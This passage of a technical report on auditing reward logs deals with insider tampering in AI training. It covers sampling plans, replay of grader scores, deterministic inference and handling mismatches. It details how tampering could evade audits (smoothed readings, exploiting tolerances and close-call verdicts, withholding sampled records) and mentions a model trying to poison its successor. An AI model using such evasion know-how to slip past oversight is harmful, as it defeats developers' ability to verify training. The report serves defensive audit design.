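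Insiders can also learn a rotation. If the auditor checks one of 20 task types each month in a fixed order, insiders know that the type just checked will go unchecked for the next 19 months. Choosing the type at random each month removes that certainty, as long as the auditor can pick the same type twice in a row. Checking a few episodes of every type each month is usually even better.

### Weighting by influence on training

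The insider wants to change the model, and some scores influence it more than others. The argument for uniform sampling wrongly assumes that all altered scores are equally useful to the insider.

Suppose that an altered score in a certain stratum changes the model w times as much as an ordinary one. To get the effect of 1,000 ordinary substitutions, the insider needs only 1,000 ÷ w substitutions there, so:

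miss probability ≈ (1 − r)^(1,000/w)

The insider now picks the stratum where the sampling rate is lowest relative to influence. To avoid leaving one stratum easier to exploit than the others, the auditor should make the sampling rate proportional to influence.

Suppose 100,000 of the 1,000,000 episodes each have four times the influence of any other episode. If episodes are sampled in proportion to influence, 923 of the 3,000 checks go to the influential episodes and 2,077 to the other 900,000.

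| Plan | Detection of 1,000 ordinary substitutions | Detection of 250 influential substitutions |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 95% | 53% |
| Proportional to influence | 90% | 90% |

Proportional sampling raises the guaranteed detection probability from 53% to 90% with no extra checks. If the special episodes turn out to matter no more than the others, the auditor loses only five percentage points of detection probability.

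The auditor can estimate part of this influence from the committed scores, because a false success gets a larger advantage in a group of failures than in a group with several real successes.

An auditor who weights episodes by logged advantage can miss tampering. If an insider changes a group's only success to a failure, every logged advantage in the group becomes zero, so the auditor never checks it. It is safer to weight each episode by how much its advantage could have changed if the grader had given a different score. By that measure, groups with uniform scores are among the most important to check.

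An insider may also need to alter the scores on only one topic. If 1,000 episodes concern a particular politician and the insider alters the scores of 100 of them, 30 checks within that topic give a 95% chance of detection. But the auditor doesn't know which topic the insider cares about, and giving 1,000 topics of this size the same protection would take 30,000 checks. The auditor therefore has to reserve this level of checking for a short list of topics where tampering would do the most damage.

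### Weighted sampling in ReplayAudit

An auditor can also weight the sample by how suspicious each record looks. ReplayAudit, the system by Xia and colleagues, ranks training steps by the change in training error since the previous step and the size of the weight update, both of which the audited company reports. It measures how far each reading lies from the median, adds the two results and flags the top 15% of steps. About 80% of the checks go to flagged steps. The rest go to steps drawn at random from all those not yet selected, including flagged ones.

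The researchers tested this on 200-step fine-tuning runs of a 7-billion-parameter model. In three runs, they quadrupled the learning rate (which controls the size of each weight update) at five steps. In three others, they skipped the update at five steps.

| | Learning rate quadrupled | Update skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty steps that the system flagged | 9 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Chance that ten weighted checks select a faulty step | 64% in every run | 5%, 30% and 5% |
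| Chance with ten uniform checks | 23% | 23% |
| Weighted checks needed for a 90% chance | 19 in every run | 92, 33 and 92 |
| Uniform checks needed for a 90% chance | 74 | 74 |

Weighting worked very well when the fault produced unusual readings, but it did worse than uniform sampling for skipped updates in two of the three runs.

The researchers then measured how long complete audits took on a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters, again with enough checks for a 90% chance of selecting a faulty step. For five learning-rate changes, weighting reduced the number of checks from 37 to 12 and the audit time by 49%. For ten changes, it reduced the checks from 20 to 6 and the time by 67%. For five skipped updates, none of which the system had flagged, it increased the checks from 37 to 46 and the time by 38%. In the two cases where weighting helped, time fell by a smaller percentage than the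 number of checks, partly because an auditor often has to repeat earlier steps to reach the selected one.

These savings are a best case because Xia and colleagues set the number of checks using their knowledge of where the faults were, which a real auditor wouldn't have. They timed all the audits on a single honest run so that early rejections wouldn't distort the comparison.

An insider can also make a faulty step look normal. When the researchers replaced the readings at the faulty steps with smoother values, the system flagged none of them. A 90% chance of selecting at least one faulty step then required 92 weighted checks, compared with 74 uniform ones. Replaying a faulty step would expose the false reading, but the smoothing makes the auditor less likely to select that step.

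The second draw doesn't guarantee much coverage of unflagged steps. Some of its checks go to flagged steps that the first draw left out. In the million-episode example, this would lower the detection probability from 51% to about 45%. With four checks or fewer, rounding assigns every check to the flagged steps, so there is no second draw.

Suspicion is still a good reason to add checks, since a sudden jump in scores could come from a bug or a careless insider. But these checks should come on top of the minimum rate, because a careful insider will try to make altered episodes look ordinary.

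### What inspection games add

Game theorists call a contest between an inspector and a potential rule-breaker an inspection game. If the inspector can't check everything, any fixed choice of what to check fails once the rule-breaker knows it. The inspector has to choose at random, with probabilities that leave the rule-breaker no better off breaking the rules in one place than another. For a reward log, sampling entries in proportion to their influence does this.

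Still, the auditor shouldn't leave every decision to chance. Suppose a run has two task types with 500,000 episodes each, and the auditor tosses a coin after the seal to decide which type gets all 3,000 checks. An insider who puts 1,000 altered scores in one type has about a 50% chance of escaping. If the auditor splits the checks evenly, that chance falls to 5%. Spreading the checks works better because each additional check in the same type adds less to the detection probability. A coin toss makes sense only when the auditor can't divide the work, for example because a visit leaves time to set up only one private grader.

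The theory also addresses whether the insider will tamper at all. If success is worth G to the insider, getting caught costs L, and the detection probability is P, tampering pays only when:

(1 − P) × G > P × L

This is the same as P < G ÷ (G + L). If the loss from getting caught is four times the gain from success, any detection probability above 20% deters the insider. An auditor who randomly selects a quarter of all runs and has a 95% chance of detection in each would reach about 24%. The auditor can announce this figure, because the insider still doesn't know which runs or episodes will be checked.

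The same audits would not deter someone with little to lose. An agent whose government will protect them might lose only a tenth as much by getting caught as they would gain by succeeding, so the detection probability would have to exceed 91% to deter them. Xia and colleagues note that economic deterrence also requires enforceable penalties, which their experiments did not test.

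## Replaying a score and deciding whether it matches

After drawing the sample, the auditor has to decide whether each logged score is the one the declared grader would have given. This takes a fraction of a second if the grader is a program that compares two numbers. A language model grader requires more care because it can give the same input different scores even without tampering.

### The order of work for one episode

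1. Verify the opened record against the sealed root.
2. Compare the record's grader hash, answer key and random seed with the declaration, the committed task set and the committed master seed.
3. Rebuild the grader input from the raw transcript, following the declared format.
4. Compare the rebuilt input with the logged input, byte by byte.
5. Run the declared grader on the rebuilt input, using the seed from step 2.
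6. Compare the new score with the logged score, and save both.

The auditor should finish all six steps even if an early one fails, because the later steps may help explain the failure. For example, if the two inputs differ, running the grader on both will show whether the difference changed the score. A wrong input is a finding even if it didn't change the score.

### Rebuilding the grader input

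Suppose the declaration says that the grader receives the task, the model's final answer and the answer key, but not the model's reasoning. A transcript contains 9,000 tokens of reasoning followed by a 300-token answer. The auditor's program finds the marker that ends the reasoning, discards everything before it, and puts the answer into the declared template with the task and the key. The resulting input is about 500 tokens long. If the logged input has 9,500 tokens, the grader probably saw the reasoning.

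The declared format also has to cover transcripts that are incomplete or too long. If a model runs out of space before it finishes reasoning, the transcript has no end marker. If a transcript is too long for the grader, the format must specify how much to cut and from which end. Without such rules, the auditor will find differences that nobody can explain, and an insider can blame a deliberate cut on the length limit.

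Developers usually build the input with a short program. An insider might have added a rule to it, such as one that inserts a sentence of praise whenever an answer mentions a certain company. If the auditor reran that program, it would insert the same sentence, and the two inputs would match. The auditor should therefore write a second version from the declared format, or at least read every line of the developer's version.

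Comparing inputs doesn't require the grader, so the auditor can compare many more inputs than it can replay. At a millisecond each, 100,000 comparisons take under two minutes. The developer would have to open about 5 gigabytes of transcripts, at 50 kilobytes per record. The auditor can choose the extra episodes by drawing more numbers from the same seed.

### What counts as a match for each kind of grader

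A program that checks final answers should give the same answer the same score every time, so any difference is a mismatch. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a run with such graders, in which outside contributors' computers generated the episodes for a 32-billion-parameter model and ran the code it wrote. The organizers checked, among other things, that reported rewards fell within set bounds. If the bounds are 0 and 1, for example, this check catches a score of 50 but not a 0 changed to a 1.

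Code tests with time limits are less predictable, because a solution that finished in 9.9 seconds under a 10-second limit may fail on a slightly slower machine. The log should therefore include each test's result and running time, and the auditor should rerun the tests with a longer limit. The auditor can then accept a logged pass at 9.9 seconds even if the replay takes 11. If the log shows a timeout but the replay finishes in half a second, the two don't match, and an insider might have invented the timeout to suppress a success.

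A test's result can also depend on the environment it runs in. Fanucci and El Hassani (2026), in *Gumbel Substitution*, trained a model on episodes from computers they did not control. When they evaluated it on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, they left out 14 of the 500 problems. Seven needed a network connection, and in the other seven the benchmark's own solution failed in their sandbox. They also converted 14,601 terminal tasks to run offline, but kept only the 4,998 in which the reference solution passed and both an empty attempt and deliberately damaged answers failed. An auditor should run the same three checks on its own machine before training starts, while the developer can still fix or exclude a task.

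A reward model reads the whole input in one pass and returns a number such as 0.7312. It does no random sampling, but rounding differences might produce 0.7309 on a replay. The auditor has to either reproduce the original computing conditions or accept a small difference.

A language model used as a grader often writes a judgment that ends with a verdict, picking each token partly at random. Fixing the seed removes the deliberate randomness, but a rounding difference can still change one token, and every later token depends on it. The score may then jump from 0 to 1 instead of moving by 0.0003.

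If another company hosts the grader, the auditor usually can't replay it properly. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) developed methods in *DiFR* for checking a model's outputs, but they acknowledge that customers can't use them on a provider that keeps its weights private. Hosted copies of a public model can also differ from the original. The paper cites tests of the open model Kimi K2 in which some vendors' versions were only 61% to 72% similar to a reference version on coarse measures of tool use. The best substitute for replay may be for the grading company to sign every response, along with the date, the model version and a hash of the input. The auditor could then confirm that the developer logged the score it received, but not that the grading company ran the right model.

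An auditor can't rerun a human rating. If two human raters disagree on 20% of answers, a second rating is weak evidence of whether someone altered a particular score. The auditor can instead check that the score used in training is the one the rater submitted, if the rater signed it or an outside firm kept a copy. A second group of raters who don't know the original scores might reveal a large and consistent bias, but not a few hundred substituted scores.

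### Why identical runs can give different scores

As with repeated training steps, the cause is rounding, which makes a result depend on the order of the additions. A language model performs billions of additions per token, and the software that runs it orders them for speed.

Servers process several requests together in a batch, and the software often picks different routines for small and large batches. A grader's score for one episode can therefore depend on which other episodes were waiting at the same moment. Willison (2025) quotes a paper from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab that calls varying server load the primary reason that hosted language models give inconsistent answers. Karvonen and colleagues report that in one of the lab's tests, 1,000 runs of the same input through a large Qwen model produced 80 different outputs, even though the software always picked the most likely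 token.

In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how often this changes the final answer and not just the wording. They gave 1,319 school math problems to two models at three levels of server load. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the wording changed on 790 problems and the answer on 33 (2.5%). For Llama-3.1-70B, the wording changed on 484 and the answer on 16 (1.2%). These models were solving problems, not grading them, so the rates are only a rough guide to how often a verdict would change.

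Sending one request at a time doesn't always produce identical output. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports that repeating a single prompt on an Nvidia H100 processor, with nothing else in the batch, still gave different texts. At the 280th token, the model's internal score for one candidate had dropped from 24.625 to 24.5, which put another token ahead. That difference of 0.125 is the smallest that bf16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, can represent for numbers of this size. The texts no longer differed when the researchers turned off one of Nvidia's standard routines.

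Lim and Yong saw something similar in their system for proving that a company ran the right model. They prepared the same small model ten times and each time compared two repeated runs with an initial one. Four of the 20 repeats differed from the initial run, although the identifying hashes they compared always matched. They attribute the differences to the order of additions on the processor but have not found the routine responsible.

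In models that send each token through only some of their parts, the rest of the batch can also affect which parts a token uses.

### Making the grader repeatable

A developer can prevent these differences by making the grader batch-invariant. *CoRun* (2026) defines this to mean that a request gets the same output regardless of its position in the batch or what else the batch contains. The developer has to turn this on during training, because an auditor who replays each episode alone on a quiet machine may get consistent scores that don't always match those from a busy server.

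SGLang and vLLM, two widely used programs for running language models, both have a deterministic mode that uses one conservative routine for every operation. Xin and colleagues found that these modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the ordinary settings. Their own system, Detent, keeps the fast routines and fixes only the values that determine which routine runs. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long.

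Qi and colleagues instead fix the size and shape of the batch, padding it where necessary. In their tests, this took 0.5% to 0.8% longer than ordinary batching in the machine-learning library PyTorch. The result holds only for one batch size, so the log needs to record the batch size and the padded length. The auditor can then rebuild a batch of the same shape and fill the other places with any text.

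Deterministic requests can slow down ordinary ones on the same server. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test with 11 simultaneous requests, only one of which needed a repeatable answer. Throughput for the whole batch fell by 56% because every request had to use the slower deterministic routines. A developer should therefore run the grader on dedicated servers.

These figures are closer to the slowdown from repeatable grading than those from training, where Xia and colleagues found that exact replay slowed runs by 13% to 50%, nearly all because of deterministic arithmetic rather than record-keeping. Xin and colleagues also replayed 512 randomly sampled answers from each of three models, in different batches, and every one matched to the last bit. Throughput was 8% to 16% lower than with ordinary settings. If grading took up a third of a run's computing, a 16% drop in grading throughput would add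 about 6% to the total.

A 6% overhead seems reasonable when scores matter this much. However, the replayed score will match only if the auditor uses the same type and number of processors, the same software and the same tuned settings, so the declaration has to list them all. The developer should also test the deterministic mode on its own grader. Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode gave different seeded outputs in all 20 tests where another request in the batch used a different sampling method.

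### Checking a written judgment token by token

If the developer didn't use deterministic grading, regenerating a long judgment is a poor test. Fanucci and El Hassani regenerated the same text 128 times on the same processor with the same software, and only 67 versions were identical. Once one token differs, the rest of the two texts may have little in common.

A better method is to feed the logged judgment back into the grader and check, at every position, which token it would have picked given the logged text so far. An honest difference at one position counts as one mismatch and doesn't affect the comparison at later positions. This is faster than generating a new judgment, but the log must contain the grader's full judgment as well as its input and score.

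Karvonen and colleagues make the comparison stricter by reusing the original random seed. For each possible next token, the model computes a number called a logit, which is higher for likelier tokens. The software adds a random number to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. Suppose "pass" has a logit of 2.00 and a random number of 0.31, and "fail" has 1.50 and 0.79. The totals are 2.31 and 2.29, so the software picks "pass". An auditor with the same seed adds the same random numbers, so the auditor gets a different token only if rounding closes the 0.02 gap. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, more than 98% of tokens matched.

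The researchers treat the check as a hypothesis test. They run the declared model on trusted hardware, measure how much honest results vary, and set a threshold that honest results exceed 1% of the time. With enough text, the test can detect small changes. It took about 300 tokens to detect compression of the model's weights to 4 bits each, and 1,000 to 5,000 to detect a subtler compression of its working memory.

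Fanucci and El Hassani used the same kind of comparison to screen episodes from computers they did not control. They counted only positions where the model was less than 99% certain of the next token.

| Setup on the other computer | Share of tokens that matched |
|---|---|
| Final layer in 32-bit precision | 99.4% |
| Final layer in 16-bit precision | 98.6% |
| Working memory compressed to 8 bits | 98.5% |
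| Weights compressed to 8 bits | 96.3% to 97.0% |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 85.4% to 85.6% |

They accepted an episode if at least 90% of these tokens matched. They chose this generous limit to keep episodes from slightly outdated versions of the model. A limit of 95% would have excluded the 4-bit setup without rejecting any honest episode from the current version. They say they can't guarantee that they would detect a forger who stays within the limits.

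Such a limit would be far too loose for a grader. Suppose a judgment has 200 uncertain tokens. An honest replay differs on about three of them, and a 90% limit allows 20 differences. An insider can turn the verdict from "fail" to "pass" by changing only one token. They could also change one word near the beginning, from "incorrect" to "correct", and let the real grader generate the rest.

The size of each gap gives more information than the number of mismatches. Fanucci and El Hassani measured how far each logged token's total fell below the winning token's. In honest episodes with 32-bit final layers, the largest gap was 0.19. A forged verdict on a clearly wrong answer would probably have a much larger gap, so an auditor could reject any judgment containing a token whose gap exceeds a limit slightly above the honest maximum. They set their own limit at 8 to tolerate outdated versions of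 the model.

### Fingerprints of the grader's calculations

Another approach compares the model's internal values. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) takes the 128 largest values from the model's last layer after every 32 tokens and packs them into a 258-byte fingerprint. It uses the largest values because rounding affects small ones more. A checker runs the model over the same text and compares the values.

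Each value consists of an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives the finer digits. The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much on average. Across several processors and software versions, honest runs differed in at most 28 exponents. When the researchers secretly added an instruction to the prompt, at least 67 exponents differed, even for a short instruction to praise tacos. Jaghouar and colleagues used these fingerprints in the INTELLECT-2 run, where producing them slowed generation by about 1%.

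In a reward audit, a fingerprint could reveal that the grader's input contained an extra sentence or that someone had substituted an unrelated model. It is much weaker against an insider who has trained the declared grader slightly further to favor certain answers. Ong and colleagues say that such slight changes, and minor prompt edits, are significantly harder to detect. A fingerprint also doesn't show that the model generated the text, as operators of the network described in *grail-v0* found when participants edited their answers. If the auditor has the grader's weights, rerunning the grader and strictly checking the verdict is the better test.

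Lim and Yong raise a more basic problem with checking each layer of a network within a tolerance. They cite Or Zamir, who constructed networks in which small deviations at each layer, all within the tolerance, steer the final result. Even if every intermediate value is nearly right, then, an auditor can't assume that the score is right.

### Small changes to numerical scores

A tolerance on the score itself can also leave room for tampering. Suppose a reward model scores eight attempts at 0.500 each, and the auditor accepts any difference up to 0.01. An insider raises one score to 0.509. Under DeepSeek's formula, this attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone success among seven failures. The replay returns 0.500, so the auditor records a match.

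The insider would look for groups like this, where the honest scores are nearly equal. The developer can make the attack harder by rounding scores before computing advantages. If it rounds to the nearest 0.05, then 0.500 and 0.509 both become 0.50 and the group has no effect on training. Scores close to a rounding boundary, such as 0.524 and 0.526, would still end up 0.05 apart, so rounding would only reduce the insider's opportunities, while exact replay avoids the problem.

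### How many mismatches should raise an alarm

With exact replay, one mismatch in the sample is enough to raise an alarm. If honest replays sometimes produce mismatches, the auditor has to raise an alarm only when there are more than expected.

If a language-model grader gives a different verdict on 0.5% of honest replays, an auditor who samples 3,000 episodes should expect 15 mismatches on average without any tampering. An alarm set at 20 mismatches would go off in about one honest audit in eight, and one set at 26 in about one in 160. The table shows the lowest alarm level that keeps false alarms at or below 1%, and the chance that an alarm at that level detects substitution at each of two rates.

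| Episodes replayed | Honest mismatches expected | Alarm at | Detection if *p* is 1% | Detection if *p* is 0.1% | Detection of 0.1% with exact replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.5 | 6 | 29% | 1% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 12 | 81% | 2% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 15 | 26 | 99.9% | 4% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 68 | Nearly 100% | 16% | Nearly 100% |
| 30,000 | 150 | 180 | Nearly 100% | 51% | Nearly 100% |

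The loss is severe at low substitution rates. When *p* is 0.1%, detection falls from 95% to 4%, because a sample of 3,000 contains about three substitutions on average, and three extra mismatches are hard to notice when the number in an honest run often varies by four. The lowest rate that this sample can detect with 95% probability rises from 0.1% to about 0.67%. Restoring 95% detection at 0.1% would take about 87,000 replays, 29 times as many.

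The auditor also has to know the honest rate accurately. If the auditor believes it is 0.5% but it is really 0.6%, a clean log will produce 18 mismatches on average, the same as a log with an honest rate of 0.5% and a *p* of 0.1%. The auditor should measure the rate by repeatedly grading a large set of episodes under training conditions. It shouldn't accept the developer's figure, because an insider could raise the alarm level by inflating that figure.

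Mixing hardware has a similar effect. When Karvonen and colleagues combined honest results from two types of processor, the range of normal variation for one model became too wide for their standard test to detect a small change in the model's sampling settings. The test worked again when the checker used the same setup as the original. A developer should therefore grade the whole run on one type of machine if it can.

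### A second look at each mismatch

The auditor can recover much of the lost detection by examining each mismatch instead of just counting them. Suppose the log records a 1 for an episode and the replay returns a 0. The auditor runs the grader 100 more times on that input, with different texts in the batch. If 40 of the runs return a 1, the verdict was close and rounding could explain the mismatch. If none do, rounding is an unlikely explanation. For 18 mismatches this takes 1,800 extra runs, fewer than the original 3,000. A few honest mismatches may still look suspicious, and the auditor can resolve those with more runs.

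This procedure should expose most changes to clear verdicts, but it doesn't help with close calls. If every honest mismatch came from an episode whose verdict had a 50% chance of going either way, a mismatch rate of 0.5% would mean that 1% of episodes were this uncertain. That is 50,000 episodes in the 5-million-episode run, at least ten times the number of substitutions in the planning range. An insider could choose the verdict in any of them, and each choice would look like chance in the reruns.

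An insider who used this freedom everywhere would leave a pattern, because in honest mismatches the log should be higher than the replay about as often as it is lower. If all 15 went the same way, the probability of that happening by chance would be about 1 in 16,000. But an insider who chose only the close calls on one political topic would add very little to the imbalance. Deterministic grading with a committed seed removes this opportunity, because each close call then has only one correct verdict.

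### The auditor's own grader and hardware

All of these tests assume that the auditor is running the declared grader. If the developer runs it on the auditor's behalf, an insider can have the server look up each episode in the log and return the logged score, so every replay would match. Karvonen and colleagues describe a related trick in which a company runs the proper model only for the type of request that customers can check.

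The auditor needs its own copy of the grader on the same isolated machine that it uses to verify the hashes. That machine shouldn't contain the logged scores, which a separate program can compare with the replayed scores afterward. The auditor also needs software it can trust to run the grader, since a modified version could use the correct weights but add a bonus to certain answers. It can build the software from public source code, or inspect the developer's code and compile it.

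Independent hardware is harder to arrange, because exact replay requires the same type of processor that the developer used. If that is a common Nvidia processor, the auditor can buy or rent one from another supplier. If the developer uses chips that nobody else has, the auditor can pick one of the developer's machines at random after the seal, erase it and install its own software. The auditor can also replay the sample on independent hardware, accepting differences within a tolerance, as a cross-check in case the developer's machine has been rigged. Xia and colleagues point to a system called Hawkeye that reproduces the matrix multiplications of Nvidia processors exactly on an ordinary CPU. If such methods extend to whole models, auditors may no longer need matching hardware.

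Before the real replay, the auditor should test the replay and comparison process with false records. It can take 50 episodes it has already graded, change their recorded scores, and mix them into the sample. If the comparison reports a match for any of the 50, the auditor should find out why before trusting the other results.

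## Acting on clean samples, mismatches and refusals

After the replay, every sampled episode is a match, a mismatch or a record that the developer didn't produce. Before training, the developer and auditor should agree on what follows each result, who hears about it first and how long each step may take. If they wait until afterward, a developer with a bad result can argue that it shouldn't count.

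### What an auditor can sign after a clean sample

Suppose an auditor replays 2,995 episodes from the 5-million-episode run and all the scores match. The auditor could sign this statement:

> The log we sealed on December 1, 2026, contains 5,000,000 episodes. We did not check 100,000 of them, which came from computer-use tasks. We drew 2,995 episodes at random from the other 4,900,000 and ran the declared grader on each. The developer produced every record we requested, and every score matched. If someone had substituted 0.1% or more of the 4,900,000 scores in a way our replay can expose, a sample of this size would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one substituted score. We did not test whether the developer trained the model on the logged scores.

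Several shorter statements would claim too much:

| Overclaim | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "Nobody tampered with the rewards." | A sample of this size would miss 250 altered scores about 86% of the time. |
| "There is a 95% chance that the run is clean." | The 95% is the chance of catching a given amount of tampering. The chance that a run is clean also depends on how common tampering is. |
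| "At least 99.9% of the scores are correct." | The replay shows what the declared grader returns, and a model can fool the grader. |
| "The model has no hidden loyalties." | Someone could have planted one at another stage of training. |

OpenAI likewise recommends that reports by outside evaluators state which claim a test was designed to support. *Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on 28 earlier works on AI evaluation, lists six things a report should describe: who the auditors are, what they examined, their methods, their access, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. For a spot check, the integrity section should give the sealed root, the beacon round and the sampling program, so that anyone can repeat the draw.

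Readers can't check evidence that stays on the developer's premises, so the auditor should identify the conclusions that rest on it. For example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed part of an Anthropic risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* and tried to mark each place where nonpublic evidence informed its conclusions.

### Two mismatches in 459 episodes

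Suppose an auditor replays 459 episodes, enough for a 99% chance of detecting a substitution rate of 1%, and finds two mismatches. Both times the log records a 1 and the replay returns a 0. If the grader gave a different verdict on 0.5% of honest replays, two mismatches would be unsurprising. But this developer used deterministic grading, so even one mismatch is cause for alarm.

The auditor first has to preserve the evidence. They finish the sample, copy the opened records and notify a contact outside the training team, because the insider may be on that team. The developer then suspends all automatic deletion and saves the full log, the checkpoints, the grading software and its change history, and the server login records. Lim and Yong note that a later, fuller audit is possible only if the developer has kept the original data. Their software doesn't enforce this, so the audit agreement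 should require it.

Next, the auditor checks for numerical causes by confirming that the replay used the declared processor, software and settings, then repeating it on a second machine. In this example, 100 more runs on each input all return 0, so rounding is a very unlikely explanation.

Two mismatches in 459 is a rate of 0.44%, but the sample is small, so the exact 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.05% to 1.57%. A sample of 459 would have a 2.5% chance of containing two or more mismatches if the true rate were at the lower limit, and the same chance of containing two or fewer if it were at the upper limit. In a run of 5 million scores, the interval corresponds to about 2,600 to 78,000 false scores.

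To narrow this down, the auditor draws 5,000 more episodes at random from the same sealed log, using a beacon round fixed by the original rules. Suppose 20 of them don't match. The estimated rate is then 0.40%, with an interval of 0.24% to 0.62%, or about 12,000 to 31,000 scores. The auditor calculates this from the second sample alone. They drew it only after the first one had turned up mismatches, so including the first would tend to push the estimate up.

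The auditor also replays episodes related to the known mismatches, such as other attempts in the same groups, episodes graded by the same server and episodes on tasks of the same type. These replays help locate the cause, but the auditor excludes them from the estimate for the whole run because it chose them where mismatches seemed likely.

### Telling a fault from tampering

The 20 mismatches might all come from one grading server between steps 6,100 and 6,400. Investigators find that the server had missed an update and was running an old version of the grader, although it logged the new version's hash. It graded 40,000 episodes in that period. The auditor replays 200 of them and finds 100 mismatches, which suggests about 20,000 false scores, in line with the estimate from the random sample. Some of the mismatched scores are too high and others too low. The auditor then runs the old version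 on the mismatched episodes and gets exactly the logged score for every one.

That last test is the most convincing, because if an old version of the software caused the wrong scores, running it should reproduce the same scores that are in the log. If it reproduces only 14 of the 20, the other six still need an explanation.

Tampering might look different. Suppose the 20 mismatches come from many servers throughout the run, and no earlier version of the grader reproduces them. All 20 logged scores are too high, which would happen about once in a million such samples if errors were equally likely to go either way. Eighteen of the answers recommend one company's products, compared with only 1% of episodes in the random sample. The pattern benefits that company, and no known fault explains it.

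Neither test is conclusive by itself. An honest fault can push every score in the same direction, for example if the software records a pass whenever a test times out. An insider can also make tampering produce mismatches with a shared, innocent-looking cause, perhaps by leaving an old grader on the server that handles a particular topic. Investigators should find out who made the change, whether that person had a reason to know its effect, and whether anyone reviewed it. If nobody can explain the mismatches by the agreed deadline, the developer should treat them as tampering and hold back the model.

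Even if the fault was accidental, the model trained on false scores. The developer should look for the same fault in other runs, since Anthropic's error with grader inputs also affected two earlier models. If the cause was tampering, replacing the altered scores isn't enough, because the insider may also have had access to training data, checkpoints or other graders.

### Missing records and refusals

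The auditor has to treat a sampled record that the developer can't or won't open as a mismatch. Suppose an insider has altered 5,000 of the 5 million scores. A sample of 2,995 episodes contains about three altered scores on average. If the auditor excuses missing records, an insider who can make the altered records in the sample disappear cuts the chance of detection from 95% to zero, while 99.9% of the sample still passes.

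Lim and Yong account for a company that refuses to answer after seeing which parts of its work the auditor picked. They say refusal must not count as acceptance. They also say a service can record missed deadlines, but they leave the penalty to whoever runs the service. The rules for a reward audit should set a deadline for opening records and count each record still unopened after it as a mismatch. They should also cover refusals to hand over the grader, its weights or access to the right machine.

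In its review of OpenAI's grading accident, Redwood Research describes three ways to treat information that a company doesn't share. A reviewer can assume that the information would support the company, set aside any claim that depends on it, or assume that the company is sharing selectively to persuade. The reviewer found OpenAI's case very reasonable on the first assumption and not at all convincing on the last. When records go missing after a draw, the auditor has to make the last assumption, because the insider knows which ones to withhold.

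Some data loss is genuine, so the rules can allow for it. The safest allowance covers only losses that the developer reports before the seal. At that point the insider doesn't know which records the auditor will draw, so to be sure of hiding all 5,000 altered records, the insider would have to report every one of them as lost.

If the rules allow 500 lost records, the auditor should assume that all 500 could be false and add them to the upper limit on altered scores. After 2,995 clean replays, that raises the limit from about 5,000 to 5,500. An auditor trying to detect as few as 500 substitutions needs a much smaller allowance, perhaps 50. If the developer reports more losses than the rules allow, the audit is incomplete and the run doesn't pass.

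Disks can also fail between the seal and the draw. The developer can guard against this by keeping an encrypted second copy of the log with another company. If there is no second copy, the auditor can ask for 20 unsampled records from the disk that the developer says failed. If the developer produces all 20, the claim is probably false. But an insider could destroy the whole disk, so the auditor shouldn't count a missing record as a pass even when the disk really did fail.

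### Auditing during the run or at the end

Auditing during a run, rather than only at the end, can greatly reduce the amount of training that has to be repeated. Suppose an insider alters scores from step 2,000 of 9,766 until the end of the run. If the auditor checks the log after each tenth of the run, the third audit comes at about step 2,930. If it finds the tampering, the developer can return to the checkpoint at the end of the second tenth and repeat about 980 steps, or 10% of the run. If the only audit comes at the end, the developer has to repeat nearly 7,800 steps, or 80%, even if further replays reveal exactly where the tampering began. This also requires a saved checkpoint from before step 2,000.

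The first mismatch in a sample usually won't be the first altered score, so the developer should go back to the end of the last period that passed a sufficiently large audit, not to the step just before the mismatch.

A model can also do harm before training ends. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise when a developer uses a model internally, often long before release. Apollo, which tests models for deception, gives the example of a model that tries to poison its successor. A tampered model could be writing code for its developer months before a final audit.

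Audits during the run have drawbacks too. Each one shows insiders what the auditor examines, and achieving a given chance of detection in each of ten periods takes about ten times as many checks as achieving it for the whole run. If the auditor can make 30,000 checks, they could draw 300 episodes from each period as it ends and the other 27,000 from the whole log at the end. The early draws would catch large attacks sooner, and all the draws together would still have about a 95% chance of catching at least one of 500 altered scores. Training can continue while the auditor replays each sealed period.

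If the developer returns to an earlier checkpoint, it should keep the log of the abandoned steps. Otherwise, an insider could cause a crash after an unfavorable draw and let the restart erase the evidence.

### Whom a penalty deters

Audits might also discourage people from tampering in the first place. Lim and Yong give a condition for this:

audit chance × detection chance × penalty > gain from cheating

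In the largest test, an audit has a 3 in 161 chance of including a particular invalid chunk of the computation. If every job is audited, the penalty for cheating has to exceed 53.7 (161 ÷ 3) times the gain from it. If only one job in ten is audited, the penalty has to exceed 537 times the gain. The earlier inspection-game formula would give 52.7 instead of 53.7, because it assumes that cheaters who get caught also lose what they gained.

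The condition makes sense for a paid contractor, who wants money, does many similar jobs and can compare the savings from skipping work with the likely fines. Lim and Yong work for TrueOpen, which is developing a network for running language models and plans to use their method there. A contractor who skips part of a job to save 10 cents of computing would have to risk losing at least $5.37, and the network could require a deposit of that size. But Lim and Yong say the condition fails if, for example, the contractor can choose the beacon value or nobody enforces deadlines.

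A reward audit can't deter an insider who values success more than they fear the penalty, because the chance of an audit multiplied by the chance of detection can't exceed 1. Auditing every run with a 95% chance of detection lowers the penalty needed for deterrence to about 1.05 times the insider's gain. But an insider seeking power may want covert control of a model that governments rely on, and there may be no fine or prison sentence that outweighs that.

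An insider who succeeds might also escape punishment, if the model helps them gain power over the people who would impose it. A fine would not deter an AI agent. Even an ordinary employee may not feel threatened if the penalty falls on the company, which could happen because the replay shows that scores were altered but not who altered them.

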